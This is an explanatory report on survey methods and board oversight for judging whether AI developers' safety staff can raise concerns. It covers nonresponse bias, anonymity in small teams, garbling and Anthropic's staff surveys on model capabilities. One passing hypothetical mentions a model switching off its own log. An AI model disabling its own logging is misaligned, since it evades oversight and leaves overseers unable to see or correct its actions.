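The board should look at how they move together, because a change in one of them usually has several explanations.

| What changes | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns rise, and fewer people keep quiet | Staff have become more willing to speak | Whether the company has enough people to answer them |
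| Concerns rise, and fewer get a reply in time | The channel is overloaded | Which concerns waited longest, and whether a launch went ahead meanwhile |
| Concerns fall, and the reviewer finds more unreported problems | Staff have stopped speaking | What happened to the last few people who did |
| Concerns fall, few people keep quiet, and the reviewer finds little | The models or the tests have probably improved | Whether the reviewer looked in the right places |
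| Replies get faster, and appeals increase | Someone is closing cases too quickly | Ten closed cases, read in full |

In a small department, any of these could also be due to chance, so the board should wait for a second period before drawing conclusions about a team. It should still investigate any particular allegation right away.

### When managers' pay depends on the numbers

A measure tends to stop being a good one once a company rewards people for improving it, a problem that economists call Goodhart's law. A vice-president whose bonus depends on receiving few reports can earn it by discouraging them. If the bonus depends on receiving many, he can ask each team to send in two a month, and any serious reports will be hard to find among the trivial ones. A target for closing cases quickly gives investigators a reason to stop at the first plausible explanation.

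Survey scores are even easier to influence. A manager can remind his team the week before the survey that it might lose computing power if the results are bad, which could well be true. Eight people who like their manager and know that his bonus depends on their answers may answer favorably to protect him, without being asked.

Managers may want good survey scores for reasons other than money. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, uses the staff survey to help decide whom to inspect, according to NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England*. This is a sensible use of the data, but it also gives the managers of a struggling trust a reason to want favourable answers. An AI developer that publishes its scores to satisfy regulators or customers would give its own managers the same incentive.

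A company could keep survey scores and report counts out of pay decisions and judge managers on actions that someone can verify, such as whether they answered each concern by the deadline and whether their replies addressed the employee's point. Someone outside the manager's reporting line would have to read a sample of the replies to check the second, because a manager who is paid only for speed could answer every concern on the day it arrives with the same two sentences.

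## Dealing with silence and guarded answers in surveys

Suppose a company asks its 60 safety staff whether it is safe to speak up about risks. Thirty-six reply, and 27 of them say yes, so the company tells its board that 75 per cent of safety staff feel safe. Even if the question is a good one and nobody's bonus depends on the result, the figure covers only the people who replied, and it is accurate for them only if they answered honestly.

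### What 24 missing answers can hide

If none of the other 24 people feels safe, the true share is 27 out of 60, or 45 per cent. If all of them do, it is 51 out of 60, or 85 per cent. The survey can't rule out anything in between. The range is 40 points wide because 40 per cent of staff didn't reply. In general,

true share = response rate × share among those who replied + (1 − response rate) × share among those who didn't

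A director can use this to test the company's claims. "Most of our safety staff feel safe" is true if at least 4 of the 24 would have said yes, which is quite likely, but "Seventy-five per cent feel safe" is true only if 18 of them would have.

Survey firms often give a margin of error instead, which here would be about 9 points either way. That calculation assumes the company picked the 36 people at random, but they chose to reply. If they differ from those who didn't, the result has a nonresponse bias that the margin of error doesn't account for.

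The bias can go either way. An evaluator who is angry about last week's launch may be the first to reply, and a contented one may be too busy. But people who fear the survey or think it pointless also stay away, and among safety staff they probably affect the result more, so 75 per cent is likely to be too high. The order of the replies can help show which way the bias runs. If 17 of the 20 people who replied in the first week said yes, but only 10 of the 16 who needed a reminder did, the people who never replied probably feel even less safe.

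### Asking the people who didn't reply

The company can narrow the range by asking the 24 people who did not reply again. An outsider should do this, because an employee whose manager tells her that her form is missing will probably send back a positive one. The outsider should keep the list of who has replied separate from the answers. Suppose 12 more people reply and only 5 say yes. Suppose the outsider also tries to reach the 8 people who left the department in the past year, and 2 of the 6 who agree to talk say that it was safe to speak up.

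| Evidence | Said it was safe | Still unknown | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey alone | 27 of 60 | 24 | 45–85% |
| With 12 late replies | 32 of 60 | 12 | 53–73% |
| With 6 exit interviews as well | 34 of 68 | 14 | 50–71% |

The late replies alone show that the original 75 per cent was too high. But the 12 people who replied after a reminder were probably the least reluctant of the 24, so the company shouldn't assume that the other 12 agree with them.

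It could instead choose 8 of the 24 at random and put all its effort into getting an answer from each. If 3 of the 8 said yes, the best estimate would be that 9 of the 24 feel safe, bringing the total to 36 out of 60, or 60 per cent. With a sample of only eight, the true share could still plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 72 per cent.

Making the survey compulsory could hide the problem, because a frightened employee can just tick "yes" and the company wouldn't know the answer was false. It would at least notice a missing response. If the company does require everyone to return the form, each question should include the option "I prefer not to say".

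### People who have already left

A survey of current staff leaves out anyone who resigned because speaking up had achieved nothing, which makes the results look better. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that several safety staff had resigned from major AI companies in the months before September 2026. The people who stay also differ from those who leave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the nonprofit Palisade Research in an interview that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

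A department's survey score can rise because its critics leave. If 40 of 60 people feel safe and 10 of the others quit, the share who feel safe rises from 67 to 80 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A board should be suspicious when the score and the number of resignations rise together.

Exit interviews recover some of these opinions, but people who are leaving may be guarded because they want a reference or still hold shares. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's old exit contracts barred even criticism based on public facts, so someone who had signed one could hardly be frank. Other people exaggerate their complaints to justify leaving. It would help to have someone outside the company call people about six months after they leave and ask the survey questions in the same words. The calls should also include people who moved to another department, since a transfer is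 an easy way to escape a bad manager.

### Answers meant to please

People often soften a bad opinion when they expect to face the person it concerns. In *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007), business students played supervisors and rated an invented subordinate's clerical work. When the work was poor, students who expected to give the subordinate feedback rated it more leniently. Students were also more lenient if they had seen a self-rating from the subordinate, and those who had seen one and also expected to give feedback gave the highest ratings. An employee who rates her own manager has more to lose than these students did.

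Guarded answers make a company look better than it is. They can show up as contradictions within the survey, for example if 90 per cent of staff say they are comfortable raising concerns but a third say they kept one to themselves in the last six months. The company can also ask staff whether their colleagues feel safe, because people may attribute to others a fear they won't admit to having. If 75 per cent say they feel safe but only 50 per cent say their colleagues do, some of the 75 per cent may be hiding their own fear, although others may just be repeating rumours about their colleagues.

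### Fear of being traced

An employee who thinks the company can identify her form may ignore it or give a safe answer, and either makes the results too favourable. She will weigh a promise of anonymity on the first page against what she has seen happen to colleagues. After OpenAI's security officers asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, staff had good reason to doubt such promises. One insider at an AI company told AIWI that it felt "uncomfortable" even to ask about the whistleblowing procedures. Garbling the answers or setting a minimum group size helps only if staff understand and trust the protection.

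Frightened respondents tend to leave out details that could identify them. If most people answer the question about safety but a third skip the one about their team, fear is a likely explanation. Very short comments are another sign of fear, especially if people wrote long ones in earlier surveys.

A board can also compare the survey with press reports. AIWI counted sixteen cases in the twelve months to February 2026 in which AI company insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. If some of a company's staff do this in the same month that nearly all staff say they trust its reporting channel, the survey has probably missed something.

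### Loyalty and money

Many safety staff believe that the world is better off if their employer, rather than a less careful rival, builds the most capable models. They may hide a problem from a survey that the company plans to publish because they don't want to help the rival. But loyalty to the mission can also make answers more negative. Ghaffary reports that in late July 2026, more than 1,000 staff across the major AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow AI development. Someone who wants her company to slow down might give it low marks to strengthen her case. If staff give much more favorable answers in a published survey than in one that only directors will read, they are probably protecting the company.

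Money gives staff a clearer reason to answer favorably. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to list their shares, and a bad survey result could lower the price their staff get for theirs. Mary Phuong, who works at Google DeepMind, told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of what she says because an AI company pays her.

To check for this effect, a company could ask people roughly how much their shares are worth, using broad ranges, and see whether those with more to lose give more positive answers. It should also compare people of similar rank, because senior staff usually hold more shares and may really find it easier to speak up.

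### What experiments on anonymity found

In a field experiment, Antonioni (1994) had some subordinates sign their ratings of their managers and others rate anonymously. Those who signed gave higher ratings. This supports the common belief that people are kinder when they give their names, but it doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. Subordinates were more comfortable with anonymity, while managers preferred signed feedback.

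*Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three experiments with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to admit more that was unflattering, and sometimes made no difference. In all three experiments it made their answers less accurate, apparently because they took less care. So if an anonymous survey gives less favorable results than a signed one, the company can't assume that honesty explains the whole difference.

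According to Doyle's *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, a person who has to answer to the manager she is rating has a reason to appease him, but if she answers to someone who only wants an accurate rating, she has a reason to be careful. It may therefore help for a company to use an outside interviewer, who knows each person's name but never passes it on, for questions about events, and to keep full anonymity for questions about fear.

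*The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* found that managers changed their behaviour less after voluntary negative feedback if it was anonymous, and that making feedback mandatory removed or reduced this difference. Perhaps managers find it easier to dismiss voluntary anonymous critics as a few malcontents. If so, a high response rate would make survey results harder to ignore as well as more accurate.

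A company could run its own experiment by randomly giving half its staff an anonymous form and the other half a confidential one. But with only 18 replies to each form, the results would have to differ by about 28 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 600 replies to each, a difference of 5 points would be enough. Only a large company could learn much from this, and it would have to survey far more people than its safety staff.

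### Outside surveys of AI company staff

AIWI runs its survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. AIWI asks which concerns staff know about, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. The core survey takes about 5 minutes, and an optional extension takes about 10. AIWI plans to publish a report but did not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

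AIWI tells respondents that it will not compare or rank companies, so nobody can help or hurt their employer by slanting an answer. This is a sensible defence against bias from loyalty or financial interest. It tries to keep out impostors by recruiting through entry points it can verify, asking about trivial details that only insiders would know, and removing replies that contradict themselves. Removing contradictory replies could also exclude a frightened employee who named the wrong team on purpose to avoid being identified.

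The larger problem will be nonresponse. AIWI has no staff lists, so it can't work out who is missing or follow up with a random sample of them. If 300 of 10,000 eligible people answered a yes-or-no question, the share of all 10,000 who would say yes could fall anywhere in a range 97 percentage points wide. The people who answer probably already know and trust AIWI, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. Companies can also make such surveys harder to run. According to Transformer, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign about internal reporting channels.

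*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Fifty-four per cent said it had happened more than once. Forty-two per cent cited fear of an industry blacklist, and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity. The question covered concerns about a model's capability or accuracy as well as its safety, so the headline "82% of AI Workers Stay Quiet on Safety" overstates the result. Before using the figure, an assessor should ask who counted as an AI worker, how the agency found them and how many it approached.

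Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say, and that safety staff were overrepresented. When SMARTmania wrote about the interview series, Palisade had published 12 of the 22 recorded interviews.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of people not replying. The research group AI Impacts got 1,489 replies to a survey of AI researchers in December 2024. In the results, which came out in September 2026, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent harm at 10 per cent, and the mean was 18 per cent. But only about a tenth of the people the group approached replied, and the rest could hold very different views.

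### Anthropic's surveys on replacing researchers

Anthropic has published results from small surveys that asked its staff what its models can do. The surveys didn't cover its leadership or whether staff can speak freely, but they show several of the same errors, and the company used them in deciding how dangerous a model was.

In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around the model. Five initially chose an option above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

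METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. It also made these criticisms:

- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think there was strong pressure, but people may feel less free in a conversation than on a form.
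- The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- The survey told staff that it would help decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Sixteen people are a small sample, and METR's own experiments had made it doubt that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately.

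METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this judgment on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a survey of 18 employees about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. This time Anthropic didn't follow up, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. It said the results were consistent with the model being unable to replace such an employee. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic should have asked whether the results ruled out the possibility that it could, and said they didn't.

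Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold mainly because of its experience using the model every day. The Responsible Scaling Officer based that judgement partly on his conversations with employees. These conversations can be more informative than a form, but staff may be more guarded with a senior executive.

The company also asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, and the average answer was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one reading of that figure, which is that the model was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. People who answered quickly may have had something much less precise in mind, and all the respondents worked for the company that sells the model.

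An earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers was larger, but Anthropic recruited them through internal channels and direct messages, so people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

Anthropic could easily fix the one-sided follow-up. Someone who doesn't work on the model could question the five people who gave worrying answers and five of the other eleven, chosen at random, without knowing who had given which kind of answer. If some of the reassuring answers also changed, the company would know that misunderstanding had produced reassuring answers as well as worrying ones. It should publish the original answers next to the revised ones. Anyone who contacts respondents after a safety survey should do the same.

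## Protecting anonymity in small teams

A survey that records no names can still expose people in a team of eight. Their manager knows who joined last year, who argued with him in March and who is on holiday this week, and can often combine this with the results to work out who gave a particular answer.

### How a manager can identify a respondent

Job details are the easiest clue to a respondent's identity. Suppose a department of 40 has 12 evaluators and 9 people who joined in the past year. If only one person belongs to both groups, a table that splits the answers by role and tenure shows her answers separately, even though neither group is very small.

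Written comments can reveal who wrote them through spelling, a favourite word or a habit of numbering points. A manager could paste a comment into an AI model along with the team's old emails and ask who probably wrote it. The answer might be wrong, and someone would then suffer for a comment she didn't write.

Timing can also identify a respondent if the survey tool shows results as they arrive. Suppose a manager looks at noon and sees an average of 4.2 from five people. An hour later the average is 3.8 from six. The total has gone from 21 to 23, so the sixth person answered 2. If an evaluator mentioned at lunch that she was about to fill in the form, the manager knows the answer is hers.

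A unanimous result reveals everyone's answer, even without other clues. If all eight people say they kept an important safety concern to themselves, the manager knows what each of them said.

The most reliable way to work out one person's answer is subtraction. Suppose a survey asks staff to rate, from 1 to 5, how safe it is to object to a launch date, and the team's eight answers add up to 31. The manager filters the results for the London office, where seven of the eight work. Their answers add up to 30, so the eighth person, who works in Dublin, answered 1.

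Hiding the totals wouldn't stop him. The tool would still show averages of 3.9 for the team and 4.3 for London. He could multiply these by 8 and 7 to get 31.2 and 30.1, and because the real totals must be whole numbers, only 31 and 30 fit. He couldn't do this if the tool rounded both averages to 4. He can also subtract any answers he already knows, such as his own, if he took part, or ones colleagues have told him.

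### Minimum group sizes

Most employers that survey their staff set a minimum group size, the smallest number of respondents for which they will show a result, but there is no standard number. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal civil service, ran a survey of federal employees for about 20 years. According to NIH's *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019), the National Institutes of Health received its results by work unit, in units of 10. The NLRB, the federal agency for labour relations, left earlier years with fewer than 4 respondents out of its 2020 tables. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that runs its own survey of federal staff, shares no results outside the organisation for demographic groups of fewer than 30, and says it took this approach from OPM.

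Companies no longer have a current federal standard to copy. OPM announced in June 2026 that it was decentralising its survey of federal employees, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026). Agencies now run their own surveys and choose their own methods, as OPM's *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements 2026 and Beyond* (2026) explains. A company that buys a commercial survey tool should ask what minimum group size it uses and whether that counts respondents or everyone on the team. It should also ask who can change the minimum, because it doesn't protect respondents if a department head can temporarily lower it from 10 to 3.

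Even a strict minimum fails if the company publishes the numbers around the group it hides. Suppose a safety department with four teams has a minimum group size of 8, and everyone replies to a question about whether someone pressed them to change a finding:

| Team | Respondents | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 2 |
| D | 6 | Hidden |
| Whole department | 40 | 13 |

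Anyone can subtract the three visible teams' results from the total and find that 4 of the 6 people in team D said yes. To prevent this, the company also has to hide team C's results, even though that team is large enough to report on its own. Readers can then work out only that 6 of the 14 people in teams C and D said yes.

But if team C's manager receives a report on his own team, he can still subtract it from the published totals. OPM's *2018 Employee Survey Results* describes how the agency sent a report to each supervisor whose unit had enough responses. A company that does the same has to consider what each supervisor could work out from his report and the published totals, and what two supervisors could work out together.

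A better rule is to publish a group's results only if the group has at least the minimum number of people and so does the rest of any larger published group that contains it. With a minimum of five, nobody could split the results of a team of eight, because one part would always have four people or fewer. This rule would have protected the Dublin evaluator.

If a group has fewer replies than the minimum, the company should add its answers to those of a larger group instead of discarding them. Otherwise, a manager who expects bad results can avoid a report by discouraging a few people from replying. The company should also report results in broad bands, such as "more than three-quarters", so that readers can't tell whether a result was unanimous.

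### Randomised response

All of these rules control what the company publishes, but they don't help if someone sees the raw answers. Adding random noise to the answers can protect people even then. Stanley Warner proposed this idea, called randomised response, in 1965. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses a die. The respondent rolls it where nobody can see. If it lands on 1 or 2, she answers yes whatever the truth is, and otherwise she answers honestly. Nobody can tell whether her yes came from the die. Researchers can still estimate how many people have something to report, because they know that the die produces a yes about a third of the time.

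The method works only if people answer as the die roll requires. Someone with no complaint who rolls a 1 gains nothing by saying yes and might anger his manager, so he may say no. If everyone in his position does the same, every yes comes from someone with a real complaint, and the die no longer protects that person. In the model in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024), randomised response therefore works no better than asking directly.

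Experiments on randomised response have given mixed results. It worked better in Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory than their theory predicted. *Eliciting private information with noise* (2019), another laboratory study, found that it made people more truthful, even when the truth made others think worse of them. But in nine experiments, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, 2018) found that the noise could make people worry that an innocent answer would look like an admission. In most of these experiments, the method produced lower estimates than direct questions did.

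For a company that surveys the same staff every six months, how people behave once they have experience of the method matters most. Chassang and Zehnder found that participants moved towards the behaviour the theory predicted when they could learn from others' experience. Chassang and Zehnder (2019) had already concluded in a working paper that organisations can't use randomised response systematically.

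### How garbling works

With garbling, the survey software adds the noise, so the method doesn't rely on respondents following instructions to do it themselves. The software keeps every "yes" and randomly changes some "no" answers to "yes" at a known rate. The company has to word each question so that "yes" is the risky answer. "Did anyone ask you to change a finding without new evidence?" works, but "Do you feel safe speaking up?" doesn't.

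Chassang and Zehnder's theory predicts that garbling will make people more willing to report, for two reasons. A recorded "yes" is weaker evidence against the person who gave it. Answering "no" also offers less protection, because the software may record it as "yes" anyway. In their laboratory experiments, garbling did work better than direct questions. Some participants made false accusations, which slightly but persistently biased the estimates of how much the method helped.

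Suppose the software changes a "no" with probability *g*. The recorded share of "yes" answers is then the true share plus *g* times everyone else, so

true share = (recorded share − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*)

If the software changes "no" to "yes" at a rate of 0.2 and 36 per cent of the recorded answers are "yes", the estimated share of people who answered "yes" is (0.36 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 20 per cent. In a group of 100, that would mean 20 people said "yes" and 80 said "no", and the software changed 16 of the 80 to "yes".

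The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

√(recorded share × (1 − recorded share) ÷ *n*) ÷ (1 − *g*)

where *n* is the number of respondents. With 200 people it is about 4 percentage points. With 10 it is about 19, so the same estimate of 20 per cent would be compatible with a true share anywhere from zero to more than half. If only 1 of the 10 had a recorded "yes", the formula would give minus 12.5 per cent, which is impossible. Garbling at this rate requires 2.25 times as many respondents as a direct question for the same precision, assuming that people would answer both honestly.

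Only 20 of the 36 recorded "yes" answers are real, so any one of them is true only about 56 per cent of the time. This is what protects the respondent, but the protection depends on how common the problem is:

| True share | Recorded share at a rate of 0.2 | Recorded "yes" answers that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.6% | 9% |
| 20% | 36% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |

So garbling protects people least in a team where most of them have something to report. Repeated surveys also weaken the protection. Suppose a fifth of the staff have a lasting problem, and a leaked file shows that one person had a recorded "yes" in both spring and autumn. If the software made new random changes each time, the chance that she really has the problem rises from 56 to 86 per cent. The survey should therefore make it impossible to link her two forms. A single form with six garbled questions has a similar weakness,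 because if someone has a recorded "yes" to all six, it's almost certain that chance didn't produce them all.

### The experiment in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath were the first to test garbling outside a laboratory. A large clothing manufacturer let them survey 2,245 workers at two of its plants. Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university institute phoned the workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened them, physically harassed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. The interviewer read out a list of actions for each kind of harassment, and the worker said yes if any had happened, without specifying which.

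The researchers randomly assigned some workers to direct questions and others to garbling at a rate of 20 per cent. Interviewers told the garbling group that the system would record every "yes" correctly but would sometimes record a "no" as a "yes". The researchers also tested whether it helped to chat with workers first to build trust, or to leave out questions about their team and supervisor.

| Kind of harassment | Reported in the comparison group | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
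|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The comparison group had direct questions, no extra conversation and the usual questions about their team. Neither of the other two measures had a clear effect by itself.

Garbling may have confused some people into saying yes. About 9 per cent of those who heard the explanation got at least one of two test questions wrong. But when Boudreau and colleagues counted all the confused workers as having said no, reports still rose by 3.6 to 3.8 points for each kind of harassment. Or the explanation may simply have made the survey sound safer, since it included the sentence "Our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue." If so, workers should also have become more open on a fourth sensitive question, which the interviewers asked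 everyone directly. They didn't, although the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule the possibility out.

Garbling also depends on people following the procedure. One interviewer didn't enter the answers as instructed, and the researchers had to discard all 101 of that person's surveys.

They made the estimates more precise by fixing the number of changes in advance, which reduces the influence of chance on the total. For every 10 workers, the system marked two and recorded "yes" for them whatever they said. Suppose 2 people in a group of 10 have something to report. If the software decides separately for each person, its random changes alone shift the estimate by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 if it always marks exactly two. But workers have less protection if the data leak. A manager who knows that the system marked two people and sees five "yes" answers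 can tell that at least three are real.

In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) describe a community survey and a pilot study in which garbling also increased reports. They planned a larger trial with 5,377 workers to compare garbling rates of 1 and 20 per cent, keeping assurances of safety as similar as possible in every group. The researchers also ask about fatal accidents at the factories, which they can check against newspapers to see whether garbling leads people to report things that didn't happen. Boudreau's (2026) trial registry entry, last updated in January, lists no results.

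If a rate of 1 per cent works as well as one of 20 per cent, companies could use it to get much more accurate figures. The lower rate would offer little protection, though, because with a true share of 20 per cent, about 96 per cent of the recorded "yes" answers would be real.

### From garment workers to safety staff

The experiment is relevant to AI developers because it dealt with the same fear, that a supervisor will punish someone for what she says about him. It also showed that a promise of confidentiality may not be enough. The researchers gave all the workers a strong promise, but those who answered direct questions still reported much less physical and sexual harassment than those whose answers were garbled. Safety staff would probably understand garbling more easily than the workers did, and they could read the code to check that it works as the company claims.

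The main obstacle is that a small team has too few people for garbling to give a reliable count. A developer with 2,000 technical staff could use it to estimate how many of them had been pressured to change a finding. In a team of eight, the software would change three or more "no" answers to "yes" about one time in five, even if nobody had anything to report.

Boudreau and colleagues estimated that in 72 per cent of the 112 teams they studied, a supervisor had threatened at least one person. They didn't know which teams these were, but the manufacturer learned from the estimate that firing a few bad managers wouldn't solve the problem. The estimate was possible only because there were so many teams. A developer with four safety teams couldn't make one with any accuracy.

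The researchers also assumed that nobody would falsely claim to have suffered harassment, because of the stigma in that setting. This is harder to assume at an AI company, where an employee would face little stigma for saying that a manager had shortened a test. An employee who wants to slow down a launch could falsely answer yes, and garbling would protect her too.

A garbled "yes" also can't justify disciplining anyone. *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (VoxDev, 2023) suggests responses mild enough for an innocent manager to accept, such as a training seminar or a more thorough yearly review, and says that firing someone would need further investigation. For a safety team, a suitable response might be an outside review of a few of its risk assessments. But if a model switched off its own log, someone has to describe what happened, which a yes-or-no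 answer can't do.

### Pooling, outside holders and matching

For most safety departments, simpler remedies will help more than garbling. One is to pool the results of small teams that share a senior manager, such as teams C and D in the table. This hides individuals well, but it can also hide a bad manager. If all 6 people in team D are afraid and nobody in team C is, the pooled result is 43 per cent, and the vice-president can't tell which team has the problem.

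The company could instead pool several surveys of the same team. This keeps the result specific to one manager, but that manager may have moved on by the time the result is ready. The pooled periods must not overlap, because if the company publishes a total for spring and later one for spring and autumn combined, anyone can subtract the first from the second to find the autumn answers.

A university, survey firm or other outside organization can hold the raw data so that managers can't see individual forms or experiment with filters. The federal survey worked roughly this way. OPM emailed it directly to staff at the National Institutes of Health, no data passed through the institutes' own servers, and OPM's contractor had a legal duty to protect individual responses. An outside organization can also ask a respondent a follow-up question or explain how her answer might expose her. But if it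 knows who she is, it can promise her confidentiality but not anonymity.

The outside holder can also paraphrase comments to disguise the writer's style. "They binned 200 of my 300 runs so we could ship on Thursday" might become "A manager shortened a test to meet a launch date." This hides her wording, but an investigator can no longer tell which test to examine. Each writer could choose whether the company sees her own words, a paraphrase or nothing. The holder shouldn't paraphrase with the company's AI model if the company can read what people type into it.

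A more ambitious remedy is for the outside holder to release a complaint about a manager only after a second employee files one about the same manager. This helps people who are willing to be the second to complain but not the first. It also gives an investigator two accounts to compare.

In the garment factories, however, this would have missed most cases. Of the teams in which at least one worker reported threats, only 17 per cent had a second worker who did so. The figure was 14 per cent for physical harassment and 8 per cent for sexual harassment. A safety team may have the same problem, because a manager who wants to change one finding needs to pressure only the person who wrote it.

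People who share a complaint may not all report it. Suppose a manager has pressured three people, and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting him, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports him is 66 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is only 22 per cent. If reports are held until a second person makes the same complaint, that protection would have to double each person's chance of reporting, to 60 per cent, for the company to be about as likely to hear of the problem as it would be without the wait.

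Matching also takes time, so it is unsuitable for a concern about next week's launch. A company that offers it should let each person who files a report set a date when the holder will ask them whether to release the report without a match, keep waiting or delete it.

### A plan for a team of eight

Suppose team C, with its eight people, wants to know whether its members can speak freely. A survey of the team alone would be unreliable as well as risky, so most of the information should come from conversations. The company could do the following twice a year:

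1. It hires an outsider, who keeps all the forms and notes and has a contract that forbids the company from asking for them. He deletes the forms once he has calculated the totals.
2. The whole department gets the same short survey about specific events. The only personal detail it asks for is whether someone works in teams A and B or in teams C and D. It doesn't ask about role, tenure or office.
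3. The survey stays open for two weeks. Nobody at the company sees any results until it closes, and then everyone gets the same report, in broad bands and without filters.
4. The outsider doesn't garble the answers. With 14 people in teams C and D, the standard error in the earlier example would be about 16 points. If the company surveys several hundred technical staff together, it can use garbling there.
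5. He invites all eight members of team C to talk to him for half an hour, away from the office. Because he invites everyone, an appointment doesn't suggest that someone has complained. Anyone who prefers not to answer can use the time to talk about something else.
6. Before he reports anything that someone told him, he reads her the exact sentence and explains who might guess that it came from her. She can change it or take it out.
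7. His findings about team C go to the vice-president above its manager, or to a director if they concern the vice-president.
8. Before he sends a report, a colleague of his who hasn't seen the forms gets a staff list with everyone's role, start date and holidays, and tries to work out who said what. If she succeeds, he removes the detail that gave the person away.

The company should also tell the team what it can't promise:

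> Your team has only eight people, so we cannot guarantee that nobody will guess what you said. We will not publish separate survey results for your team. The interviewer will know who you are, but he will not tell us, and he will check with you before he passes on anything you say. If you are the only person who could know about a problem, he will point that out and explain your options.

For example, an evaluator might disclose that her manager asked her to delete a bad result from a risk assessment. Because only she and the manager know about the request, even a paraphrase of her concern would identify her. She could use the formal reporting channel under her own name, or wait to see whether a colleague names the same manager.

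She could also ask the outsider to look for evidence that doesn't depend on her. If he reads the drafts of two recent risk assessments from each of the four teams every spring, he can include hers without drawing attention to it. The deleted result will probably be in the document's version history. The company can then question the manager about the draft without mentioning her, although he may still suspect that she told someone. The outsider should therefore offer her the before-and-after check for retaliation described earlier and start it before he asks for the drafts.

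## Giving the board its own view of management

The directors of an AI developer are usually the only people inside the company who can dismiss its chief executive. But they may meet only six or eight times a year, and the chief executive or his staff normally write the board's papers, choose the speakers and answer the directors' questions. The invented chief executive who set four launch dates before the risk assessments had begun told his board each time that the safety staff were content. An honest chief executive with contented staff would have said the same, so the directors could not have told the two apart even by reading every paper closely.

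The directors need regular information that he can't edit, including when nothing seems wrong. Asking him harder questions wouldn't help much, because he would also supply the answers.

### Sources the chief executive doesn't control

| Source | How to arrange it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The head of safety can call or write to the director who chairs the safety committee, without copying in the chief executive | She may owe him her job |
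| Private sessions | Directors see the head of safety alone at every meeting, and twice a year they see two people from lower down | Someone who has never met a director may say that all is well |
| Survey results | The outside firm that holds the data sends its report to directors and managers on the same day | An average can hide the few people who work with the chief executive |
| Channel statistics | Directors see how many reports are open, how old they are and how many concern senior executives | No reports about executives may mean that nobody trusts the channel |
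| Own staff and counsel | The board hires a technical adviser and a law firm that does no work for management, from a budget only it controls | They still depend on the company for access to its records |

Directors should meet the head of safety alone at every board meeting. If they do so only when they are worried, the chief executive will know that something is wrong and may ask her what she said. The directors should also choose for themselves which lower-ranking staff to meet. They could start with whoever wrote the most critical risk assessment since the last meeting.

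Directors need survey results that management hasn't summarised, but they shouldn't see the individual forms.

The board needs its own lawyers most urgently when it receives a serious complaint about the chief executive. The company's chief lawyer usually works for the chief executive and can't comfortably investigate their own boss. Finding a firm and explaining the background may take a week, so the directors should choose one in advance.

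Executives may object that this lets staff bypass their managers and lobby directors, and it could, especially when two departments are competing for computing power. The directors can limit the damage by giving staff no instructions and by hearing the chief executive's side before deciding anything. Their lawyers may, however, need to copy the evidence before the chief executive learns of the complaint.

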